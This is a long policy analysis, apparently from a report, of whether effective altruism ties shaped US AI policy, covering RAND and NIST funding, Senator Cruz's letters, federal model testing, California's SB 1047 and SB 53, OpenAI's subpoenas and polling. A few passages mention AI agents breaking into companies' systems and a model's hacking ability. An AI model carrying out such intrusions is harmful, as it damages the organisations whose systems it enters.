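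Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company, supplied the link to effective altruism. They told Politico that RAND was one of the two groups NIST had chosen, and that committee members and staff were concerned about its affiliation with Open Philanthropy. The policy professional said people were asking how RAND could "still" make inroads while taking the foundation's money. This account may be accurate, but a large technology company could have had its own reasons to want RAND kept away from federal testing.

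NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. Neither NIST nor RAND appears to have announced the grant since. NIST may have dropped it, delayed it or opened it to competitors.

If RAND did lose the money, the lawmakers' objection to an unannounced award explains the loss at least as well as RAND's ties to its donor do. A group with no ties to effective altruism would have met the same objection. The damage to the field's credibility is clearer, because senior members of both parties had written that they doubted its methods. But the letter did not turn Congress against the institute. In March 2024, Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to establish it.

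### Paul Christiano's appointment

On the day of Schumer's announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the AI Safety Institute. Staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also thought the agency had rushed the hiring, on direct orders from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

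VentureBeat attributed the story to at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave. This is limited evidence for a "revolt", though government scientists have good reasons to stay anonymous when they criticise a cabinet secretary.

The only named expert in the article was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order had given the institute. But he understood why scientists used to careful measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks, and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best people.

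Raimondo went ahead and made Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted a news report that described the staff opposition as rumour. No resignation in protest appears to have become public.

Christiano got the job despite his ties to effective altruism, but the appointment gave conservatives something new to attack. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* called it part of an "infiltration" of government by effective altruists. The article argued that they were helping left-wing groups in the administration censor AI, and cited Google's Gemini model, which many conservatives considered politically biased, as an example. The charge was an odd one to make against Christiano, since other critics of effective altruism accused the movement of neglecting bias and misinformation.

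### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees much of federal technology policy. In July 2024 he began by writing to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department about staff with outside funding. The White House said that agencies had completed more than 100 actions under the AI order, but they had hired only 150 people to work on AI. Cruz suspected that temporary, outside-funded staff had done some of the work, and he asked for documents and details of any such employees.

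The announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*, named Moskovitz as a leader of effective altruism who was paying for fellows in the Defense and Commerce Departments and at the National Security Council. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. But Moskovitz was a private donor who had invested in one AI company, so the example did not support that conclusion. Cruz's complaint about secrecy was stronger, because agencies did not have to report these placements to the government's personnel office.

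On 13 September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny, accusing RAND of taking part in a censorship effort by the Biden administration. He claimed that the administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked. He also quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had described AI-generated disinformation as a threat to democracy at the time of the Bletchley summit, and inferred that the AI order was a plan to control "what content Americans can see and share". He argued that RAND was involved because it had helped write the order and had researched misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security.

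The third step of this argument is the weakest, because a company could file the reports on training and testing that Section 4 required without deleting any posts. Cruz had slightly more evidence in NIST's guidance, which encouraged developers to reduce misinformation and hate speech.

Cruz relied on Politico for most of what he wrote about RAND's ties to donors and its part in the order. Politico's sources had complained that the government was doing too little about misinformation, but Cruz cited the same facts to argue that it was doing too much.

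Some of the details were also wrong:

- **Open Philanthropy.** Cruz called it "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company funds it or owns it, and the money between it and OpenAI had gone the other way. Its ties to both companies were real, but Cruz turned them into corporate control.
- **Matheny.** Cruz wrote that Matheny was one of the five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had left it nine months earlier to avoid this sort of suspicion.

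Cruz correctly put Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI gifts to RAND at $16 million, the sum of the April and October payments.

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to answer five requests. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he wanted a detailed account of RAND's role in the order, the names of staff who had worked with the government, and lists of relevant federal grants and contracts and of meetings. Cruz could not compel RAND to comply by himself because Democrats controlled the Senate. RAND does not seem to have published a reply, if it sent one.

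The letter therefore probably took up staff time and required legal advice, a smaller burden for a large institution like RAND than for a small non-profit. It also added to Republicans' doubts about RAND's credibility. But effective altruism was a minor part of Cruz's case. He mentioned it once, in a description of Tasha McCauley, and gave far more space to RAND's government contracts on misinformation. RAND would have been open to that attack even if it had received no money from Open Philanthropy.

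### The foreign-agent accusations

Two weeks after Trump won the 2024 election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about GovAI, a research centre that had started at Oxford. GovAI was about to host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a law that makes people disclose their activities and payments if they do political work in the United States for a "foreign principal".

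A group must register if it does political work under the direction or control of a foreign principal, or if a foreign principal pays for a major part of that work. In his letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz gave good evidence that GovAI had done political work. It had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at one of Schumer's forums and met policymakers in Washington. Much of this evidence came from GovAI's own annual report.

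The evidence of foreign direction was weaker. Cruz pointed out that most of GovAI's directors were foreign citizens, that its leaders lived in Britain and that it did research with the British institute. But working with a government agency doesn't mean taking its orders, and Cruz named no British payment for GovAI's work in Washington. He also did not mention Open Philanthropy, an important American funder of GovAI. His argument would have been better if it had treated GovAI as the foreign principal and its American branch or staff as the agents. He hinted at this when he called the American branch a "shell subsidiary", but then concluded that GovAI itself should register.

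The law exempts academic work, but Cruz cited Justice Department advice that any political activity would cancel the exemption. He also accused GovAI of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He did not mention effective altruism in the letter.

GovAI told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). The Justice Department did not immediately comment. There appears to have been no finding against GovAI and no order for it to register. The main effect was that GovAI had to divert effort to preparing for a possible investigation.

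In July 2026, Representative Lance Gooden and five other members of the House made a similar demand with a different target. They asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that were trying to influence American AI policy. In their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), they relied on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute about Chinese and Russian state media and about a network of left-wing groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China. They complained mainly about opposition to data centres and other AI infrastructure.

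The members did not name GovAI, Open Philanthropy or effective altruism in their letter, but they asked whether any group that campaigned on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent. That question is broad enough to include safety groups with foreign funding, even though many people in the network support the export controls that the members accused China of trying to undermine. The letter is evidence that accusations of foreign influence had become a general tactic in arguments over AI, but not that Open Philanthropy's donors caused them.

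### Did reputation or party end the order?

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The Commerce Department had not finished its rule on regular reports. Trump had called the reporting requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices", according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

Republicans had several reasons to oppose the order that were unrelated to who had helped write it. They thought it would slow American companies, help China catch up and let officials influence the output of AI models. In January 2024, Politico reported that conservatives were preparing a campaign against the order. Cruz cited that article in his letter to the Commerce Department, which is published on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. The stories about RAND gave the campaign names and dollar amounts to use.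 They may have made the order easier to attack, but a Republican president would very probably have revoked it anyway, and a Democratic one would probably have kept it.

The AI Safety Institute lasted longer than the order. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, stepped down soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In February 2025, the government reportedly planned to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees across NIST. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) warned of significant cuts at the institute. The reported plan covered the whole agency, so it does not suggest that anyone singled out the institute for its links to effective altruism.

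In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His complaint about censorship was similar to Cruz's, but he kept the organisation and gave it the job of checking that commercial AI was secure.

Some Republicans wanted the institute to do more. A month before the renaming, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee (2025), joined its leading Democrat in asking Lutnick to expand the institute's role so that it could help the government understand and prepare for China's progress in AI. If ties to effective altruism had turned Republicans in general against the institute, Moolenaar would have had little reason to defend it.

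### The return of federal testing

In 2026 the Trump administration took up Biden-era ideas that it had attacked. The main cause was Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman 2026) reported that by May CAISI had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said companies should prove that future models were safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". His proposal sounded more like the licensing schemes of 2023 than like anything in Biden's order.

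Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, was milder than Hassett had suggested in his comparison. The table compares its main terms with those of Biden's order.

| | Biden's order (October 2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | The largest models | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| What developers provide | Information about training and the results of safety tests | Access for up to 30 days before selected partners get the model |
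| Who is in charge | The Commerce Department collected reports | The National Security Agency's director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it |

The law firm Haug Partners noted that the White House insisted it was not overseeing all new models. Its order covers a narrower danger than Biden's did and relies on companies to cooperate, but it lets the government examine a model directly, while Biden's mostly asked companies to report on their own tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticised letting the same official set and apply the standard, because no outside expert could catch mistakes.

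Officials now justified testing mainly by the threat of cyberattacks and said less about existential danger. Republicans accepted federal testing once they saw an immediate security threat and could run the testing on their own terms, which undermines the idea that the network's reputation had made it politically impossible.

Links to Anthropic were still a problem for individuals. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. Goldman reported that the department had dismissed Burns a few days into the job, and that unnamed officials said they hadn't been told about the appointment. But Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through the hiring process when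 the department picked Fall.

Burns's dismissal is the clearest case of lost access in the federal government, although the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The most likely reason is that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and which the defence secretary had declared a risk to national security. Neither account of the dismissal mentions effective altruism. Two years earlier, Raimondo had appointed Christiano to the same organisation, although he had been an Anthropic trustee until he joined.

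The testing programme has since become harder for outsiders to judge. On 3 August, the White House said it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not publish the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

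CAISI also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence when the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts called the change more aspirational than accurate. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had begun having the centre's staff report informally to a White House office, even though the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

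Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who leads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, has criticised both versions of federal testing. In 2023 she welcomed the House Science Committee's letter as a sign that Congress could see the "ideological and political perspectives" behind scientific language about AI. In 2026 she told Goldman she feared the administration wanted evaluations as a political tool to "own and wield". In 2023 Congress could at least question NIST about which groups it planned to fund. The tests are now classified and the centre's research is unpublished, so outsiders have much less to check.

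## Did ties to effective altruism help defeat California's SB 1047?

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Opponents had attacked the bill's backers that summer for their ties to effective altruism, but those ties probably had little to do with the veto. Both houses passed the bill after the attacks, and reporting on Newsom's decision points to technology companies, wealthy donors and senior Democrats in Congress. A year later he signed a weaker bill from two of the same three sponsors.

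### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of these models if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No existing model was large enough to be covered in August 2024, according to 80,000 Hours.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covers harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but excludes harm from information that an ordinary person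 could find elsewhere.

Developers had different duties at each stage:

- **Before training.** They had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and publish a safety plan that explained how they would test for critical harm.
- **Before release.** They had to carry out the tests and add safeguards. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
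- **Every year.** From 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor to check that they were following the rules, and a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general.

The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, told 80,000 Hours that complying with the bill would probably cost a single-digit percentage of a model's training budget.

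### Who wrote it

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047. The bill had three co-sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose a bill or help to write it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Encode Justice was a youth movement that campaigned on many kinds of AI harm. Economic Security California Action was a progressive group whose announcement of the bill, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), emphasised cheaper access to computing power.

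Wiener was interested in the subject before the Action Fund existed. In 2023 he published an outline bill, SB 294, which would have required AI companies to test their most advanced models and made them liable for foreseeable damage, according to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* from his office. Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast that the Center for AI Safety set up the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking it for help. The Center wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work than a charity can. Wiener then asked the three groups to help him turn his outline into a full bill.

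Critics said the Center for AI Safety wrote the bill "in all but name". Calvin said the center gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Either way, the center had a large part in writing the bill. It had received about $11 million from Open Philanthropy, though the foundation made its exit grant four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

### The attack on the bill's backers

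The simplest attack on the bill was to point out who supported it. Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of EA-affiliated supporters, some of them funded by Jaan Tallinn. Goldman (2024) called this a "dismissive swipe" in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Tan's reply contained no argument about the bill and would only have persuaded people who already distrusted effective altruism.

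Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, made a fuller case in August in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He argued that "doomers", a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may well cause catastrophe, had shaped early AI policy because they were the only ones who showed up. He wrote that they soon had to compete with other experts in Washington but not in Sacramento. He added that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, one of Wiener's main causes. One of these groups, California YIMBY, had received $500,000 by the time it sponsored one of his housing bills.

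The housing grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy shared allies, but they are weak evidence that the foundation influenced his views on AI. Ball also offered an explanation unrelated to effective altruism, that California's legislators see themselves as the country's technology regulators because Congress does not act. He exaggerated when he wrote that almost everyone outside the movement opposed the bill. Its supporters included the service workers' union SEIU, the Latino Community Foundation, the software company Notion and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Elon Musk also backed it, although he had once called Wiener an "utter scumbag".

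The most damaging accusation was that Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, could profit from the bill. On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site critical of the bill, reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched publicly that week with tools for testing and securing AI models. Hendrycks had testified for the bill on 2 July. The bill would have required large developers to show that they had tested their models, and some might have paid Gray Swan to help.

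Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would be like an accountant's, checking whether a company had done what it said it would do, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that auditors would still need test data, which Gray Swan's products could supply. This was a reasonable point, because Hendrycks could have gained from the law without auditing anyone, and he had campaigned for it while he held the shares.

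On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements.

The divestment ended Hendrycks's financial interest within a week, but the accusation persisted. In August, Ball used the case to show how easily such conflicts arise. After the veto, Gorrell's *Gavin Newsom Vetos Effective Altruism's AI Bill in Win for Silicon Valley* repeated the original charge before mentioning that Hendrycks had said he would divest. Selling the shares sooner would have spared the sponsors a bad week, but critics could still have written about Open Philanthropy's grants.

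Opponents had conflicts of interest too. Nancy Pelosi cited an article against the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor. Li had founded World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Li to help lead a group on future AI rules. When supporters of SB 1047 complained, she replied that it made no sense to write safeguards without the people building AI, a defense Hendrycks could also have used.

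### Objections that did not depend on the sponsors

Most of the published objections to SB 1047 would have applied no matter who had written it. The most serious was about open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Once a model is public, its developer cannot recall it or see how people use it. Under the bill, the original developer would still have had duties over copies that others modified for less than $10 million. Opponents said that companies would stop releasing their models, which start-ups and researchers depend on. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that the bill would make creators responsible for "the whole chain of innovation" (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

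Supporters thought the same facts justified the rule. A terrorist group that removes a model's safeguards will not obey California law, so the developer's decision to release the model may be the last point at which the law can prevent harm. Whether that justifies discouraging open release depends on how dangerous the models are, which the two sides also disputed.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, thought the evidence of danger was thin. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the bill relied on tests and standards that did not yet exist, was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Her letter did not mention effective altruism or the sponsors. Eight months earlier, her committee's leaders had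 made a similar complaint to NIST about the quality of AI safety research.

Lofgren's point about existential risk resembles the charge that EA's agenda crowds out other issues, so the movement's priorities may have hurt the bill even if its donors did not. But Lofgren was criticising what the bill covered, and she would have sent much the same letter to a senator with no EA contacts who proposed the same bill. Wiener answered this kind of criticism by telling Goldman that "you can't do everything in one bill" and by pointing to other California bills on deepfakes and discrimination.

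Other objections concerned liability and jurisdiction. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, about an earlier draft, argued that developers would have to guarantee in advance that nobody could misuse their models. It also called the cost threshold "nonsensical", because a competitor could train a similar model more cheaply months later and escape the rules. A letter that Y Combinator circulated claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. That was wrong, because the draft punished only people who lied to the state about their models. Lofgren and OpenAI also argued that the federal government should regulate advanced AI.

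Wiener changed the bill in response to some of these complaints. He removed the penalty for perjury, and under the final text, developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of guaranteeing safety. At Anthropic's request, he also dropped a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division. The opposition got louder anyway. Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the details than about stopping any state from regulating the AI models themselves.

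The companies' positions do not fit the theory that effective altruists wrote the bill to protect the leading AI developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, the company closest to the movement, was neutral at first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that such regulation was premature, and the company decided only after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) that employees at leading AI companies had signed a statement supporting the bill.

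### Did the attacks change any votes?

If ties to effective altruism had made legislators reluctant to support the bill, it should have struggled in the legislature after July. The table lists the main events of 2024. Where press reports of vote counts differ, it uses the legislative record on FastDemocracy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 15 July | Fortune reports Tan's remark |
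| 19 July | Pirate Wires reports on Gray Swan |
| 25 July | Gray Swan announces Hendrycks's divestment |
| 15 August | An Assembly committee approves the bill, 11–3; eight House Democrats ask Newsom to veto it |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine. But companies, start-up founders and members of Congress were lobbying against the bill during those months, and attacks on effective altruism were a small part of that campaign. The bill still passed easily. The public seems to have liked it too. Supporters complained that one opposition poll used loaded wording, and a later poll, worded jointly by people on both sides, found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. Few respondents can have been thinking about the sponsors' donors, because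 hardly any Americans had heard of effective altruism.

The Assembly's majority was six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which left the decision to Newsom.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that the state had no role. He mentioned neither the bill's sponsors nor effective altruism.

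Newsom's veto message was a public justification and may leave out his real reasons. His worry that the bill overlooked small models was odd, since most opponents had feared that it would burden small developers. Reporting on how he decided is therefore more useful, though much of it relies on people with a stake in the outcome.

Newsom had been close to the technology industry since he was mayor of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall vote. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in California on SB 1047 and dozens of other measures in the first half of 2024. Newsom told the newspaper that his decision on a bill like this "depends on who the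 last person on the call was".

*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) described opposition from Conway, Tan and Marc Andreessen, and from lobbying firms whose principals had ties to Newsom. Catie Stewart, a former Wiener consultant, said that few politicians who might run for president would want to anger so many technology donors. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, also publicly opposed the bill. Many people thought she wanted to weaken Wiener, who was preparing to run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. The article mentions effective altruism once, to describe a group that supported the bill, and nobody in it cites the movement as a reason for the veto.

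Other accounts are similar. CSET wrote that observers pointed to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from Congress. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that because so many people in the industry called the bill dangerous, a veto may have been the safer choice for officials who could not judge the bill's effects themselves.

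Newsom also vetoed two bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks, the second on the same weekend as SB 1047. The Teamsters, a union with no connection to effective altruism, backed both bills. His record suggests he would have been reluctant to sign SB 1047 whoever sponsored it.

Hostility to effective altruism may still have hurt the bill indirectly by making some opponents fight harder. After the veto, Andreessen thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", and Tan, who had mocked the bill's EA supporters, also expressed gratitude. But investors in AI companies had commercial reasons to oppose the bill anyway. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably have opposed it "irrespective of its content".

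### The laws that passed in 2025

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action were again co-sponsors, along with a newer AI safety group, the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not co-sponsor the bill, perhaps partly because of the attacks of 2024. A connection to the earlier campaign remained, because Calvin had moved from the Action Fund to Encode.

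The contents changed much more than the sponsors did, as the table shows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100m | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue over $500m |
| Harm it aimed to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500m of damage from cyberattacks or unsupervised AI | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1bn of damage |
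| Before release | Test the model, and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not let the state forbid a release. An earlier draft would have required audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators removed that requirement. The expert group that Li helped lead had recommended more transparency in June 2025, which gave Newsom a reason to support a bill of this kind. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes.

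New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it, but only after they accepted changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Industry-funded groups opposed Bores when he ran for Congress in 2026.

The governor who vetoed SB 1047 later signed a bill that addressed the same dangers and came from mostly the same people, but demanded less of companies. This is the best evidence that the bill's contents and the industry's resistance mattered more than its sponsors' ties to effective altruism. The comparison is imperfect because by late 2025 AI models were more capable and President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules, which strengthened the case for state action.

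The accusations continued, but their main target changed. Tan and Pirate Wires had attacked the non-profits and their donors. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks attacked Anthropic as a company that might benefit from the rules.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Some groups did lose time and money by supporting SB 53. In early August 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally, according to *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Encode had three full-time employees (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Calvin said that OpenAI demanded his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

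The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called them routine fact-finding. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring plan, which was also an issue in the lawsuit, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about contacts with Musk. OpenAI's need for Calvin's messages to legislators about an AI transparency bill is less clear.

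OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project. A judge questioned the scope of OpenAI's demands that August, and Johnston avoided handing over everything the company wanted. But according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

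OpenAI's subpoenas forced Encode and the Midas Project to divert effort to defence, but effective altruism was probably not why OpenAI sent them. OpenAI said it was concerned about Musk, and groups with no EA ties could have received the same demands if they had opposed its restructuring. Because Encode and the Midas Project were small, the subpoenas burdened them more than Senator Cruz's letter had burdened RAND. Encode kept campaigning, and SB 53 became law less than two months after the subpoenas arrived.

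## Does the effective altruism label turn the public against AI rules?

The label probably doesn't turn the public against AI rules, because very few Americans know what effective altruism is. Many more are worried about AI, and they can support rules for it without knowing who else supports them. The label means more to politicians and people in the technology industry. In September 2026 the Trump administration made the label part of a slogan, but within about a month it was setting up its own system for reporting AI incidents.

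### What voters know about effective altruism

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but the share fell to 1–2% after checks like those used in 2023, and to under 1% on the stricter test. FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried were much better known, at 16% and 20%, though both shares had fallen since the year before.

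The table compares opinions in that survey with those in the previous one, reported in *Pulse 2024*. The first row gives ranges because the figures depend on how strictly the researchers checked that people knew the movement.

| | July–September 2024 (4,890 adults) | February–April 2025 (about 5,600 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| People who knew of effective altruism | 51–70% positive, 22–38% negative | 65–70% positive, 20–28% negative |
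| People who did not, after reading a short description | 64% positive, 9% negative | 57% positive, 7% negative |

Only 1% of respondents, about 50 people, knew of effective altruism, and Rethink Priorities found no reliable change in this group's opinions. If the 2025 figures are even roughly right, fewer than one adult in 150 both knew of the movement and disliked it, which is far too few to turn national opinion against AI rules.

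Everyone else's reactions give some idea of what would happen if the label became better known. Most people liked the short description they read, which named AI among the movement's concerns, but the description was favorable and left out FTX. Democrats were more positive than Republicans, by 67% to 50%, and approval had fallen most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Those groups would probably be the most receptive to a hostile description.

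There is less evidence from after the administration's attacks. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, replied to the slogan in October 2026 in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. Singer (2026) cited The Economist as saying that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. That agrees with the 2025 survey, but it does not show how many people have since learned the term from the movement's opponents.

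### What voters think of AI

Forlini reported in September 2026 that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That is more than 30 times the share who had really heard of effective altruism in 2025. Forlini added that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking the movement. This doesn't show that the attacks backfired, because they followed a series of break-ins by AI agents and warnings from the heads of leading AI companies, either of which could have alarmed people more than a post about effective altruism.

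People who fear AI do not necessarily dislike it. Echelon Insights found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 40% unfavourably. If both polls are accurate, at least 16% of Americans like AI and think it might destroy humanity.

People who worry about AI don't necessarily want the same rules. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) reported that "poll after poll" showed deep concern, especially among the young and people nervous about their jobs. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI may want a different law from someone who expects a catastrophe.

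Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the effect of the label. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI, but not who was behind the message. A direct test would show everyone the same proposal, such as a rule that companies must test models before release, and randomly assign some people to be told that effective altruists wrote it, others that an AI company did, and the rest nothing about its origin. If support fell only among people told that effective altruists wrote it, the label would be to blame. If support fell just as much among those told that a company wrote it, people would probably distrust any sponsor with an interest in AI. Surveys can show that too few people knew the label by 2025 for it to do much harm, but without such a test they can't show whether it would do harm if everyone knew it.

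### How a criticism became a government slogan

In 2023 most critics of the network in Washington were researchers and watchdogs who wanted to know who was paying for the advice lawmakers received. David Sacks went further in November 2025, a few weeks after accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused public distrust of AI. He named Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz among its backers. He also cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that wanted strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

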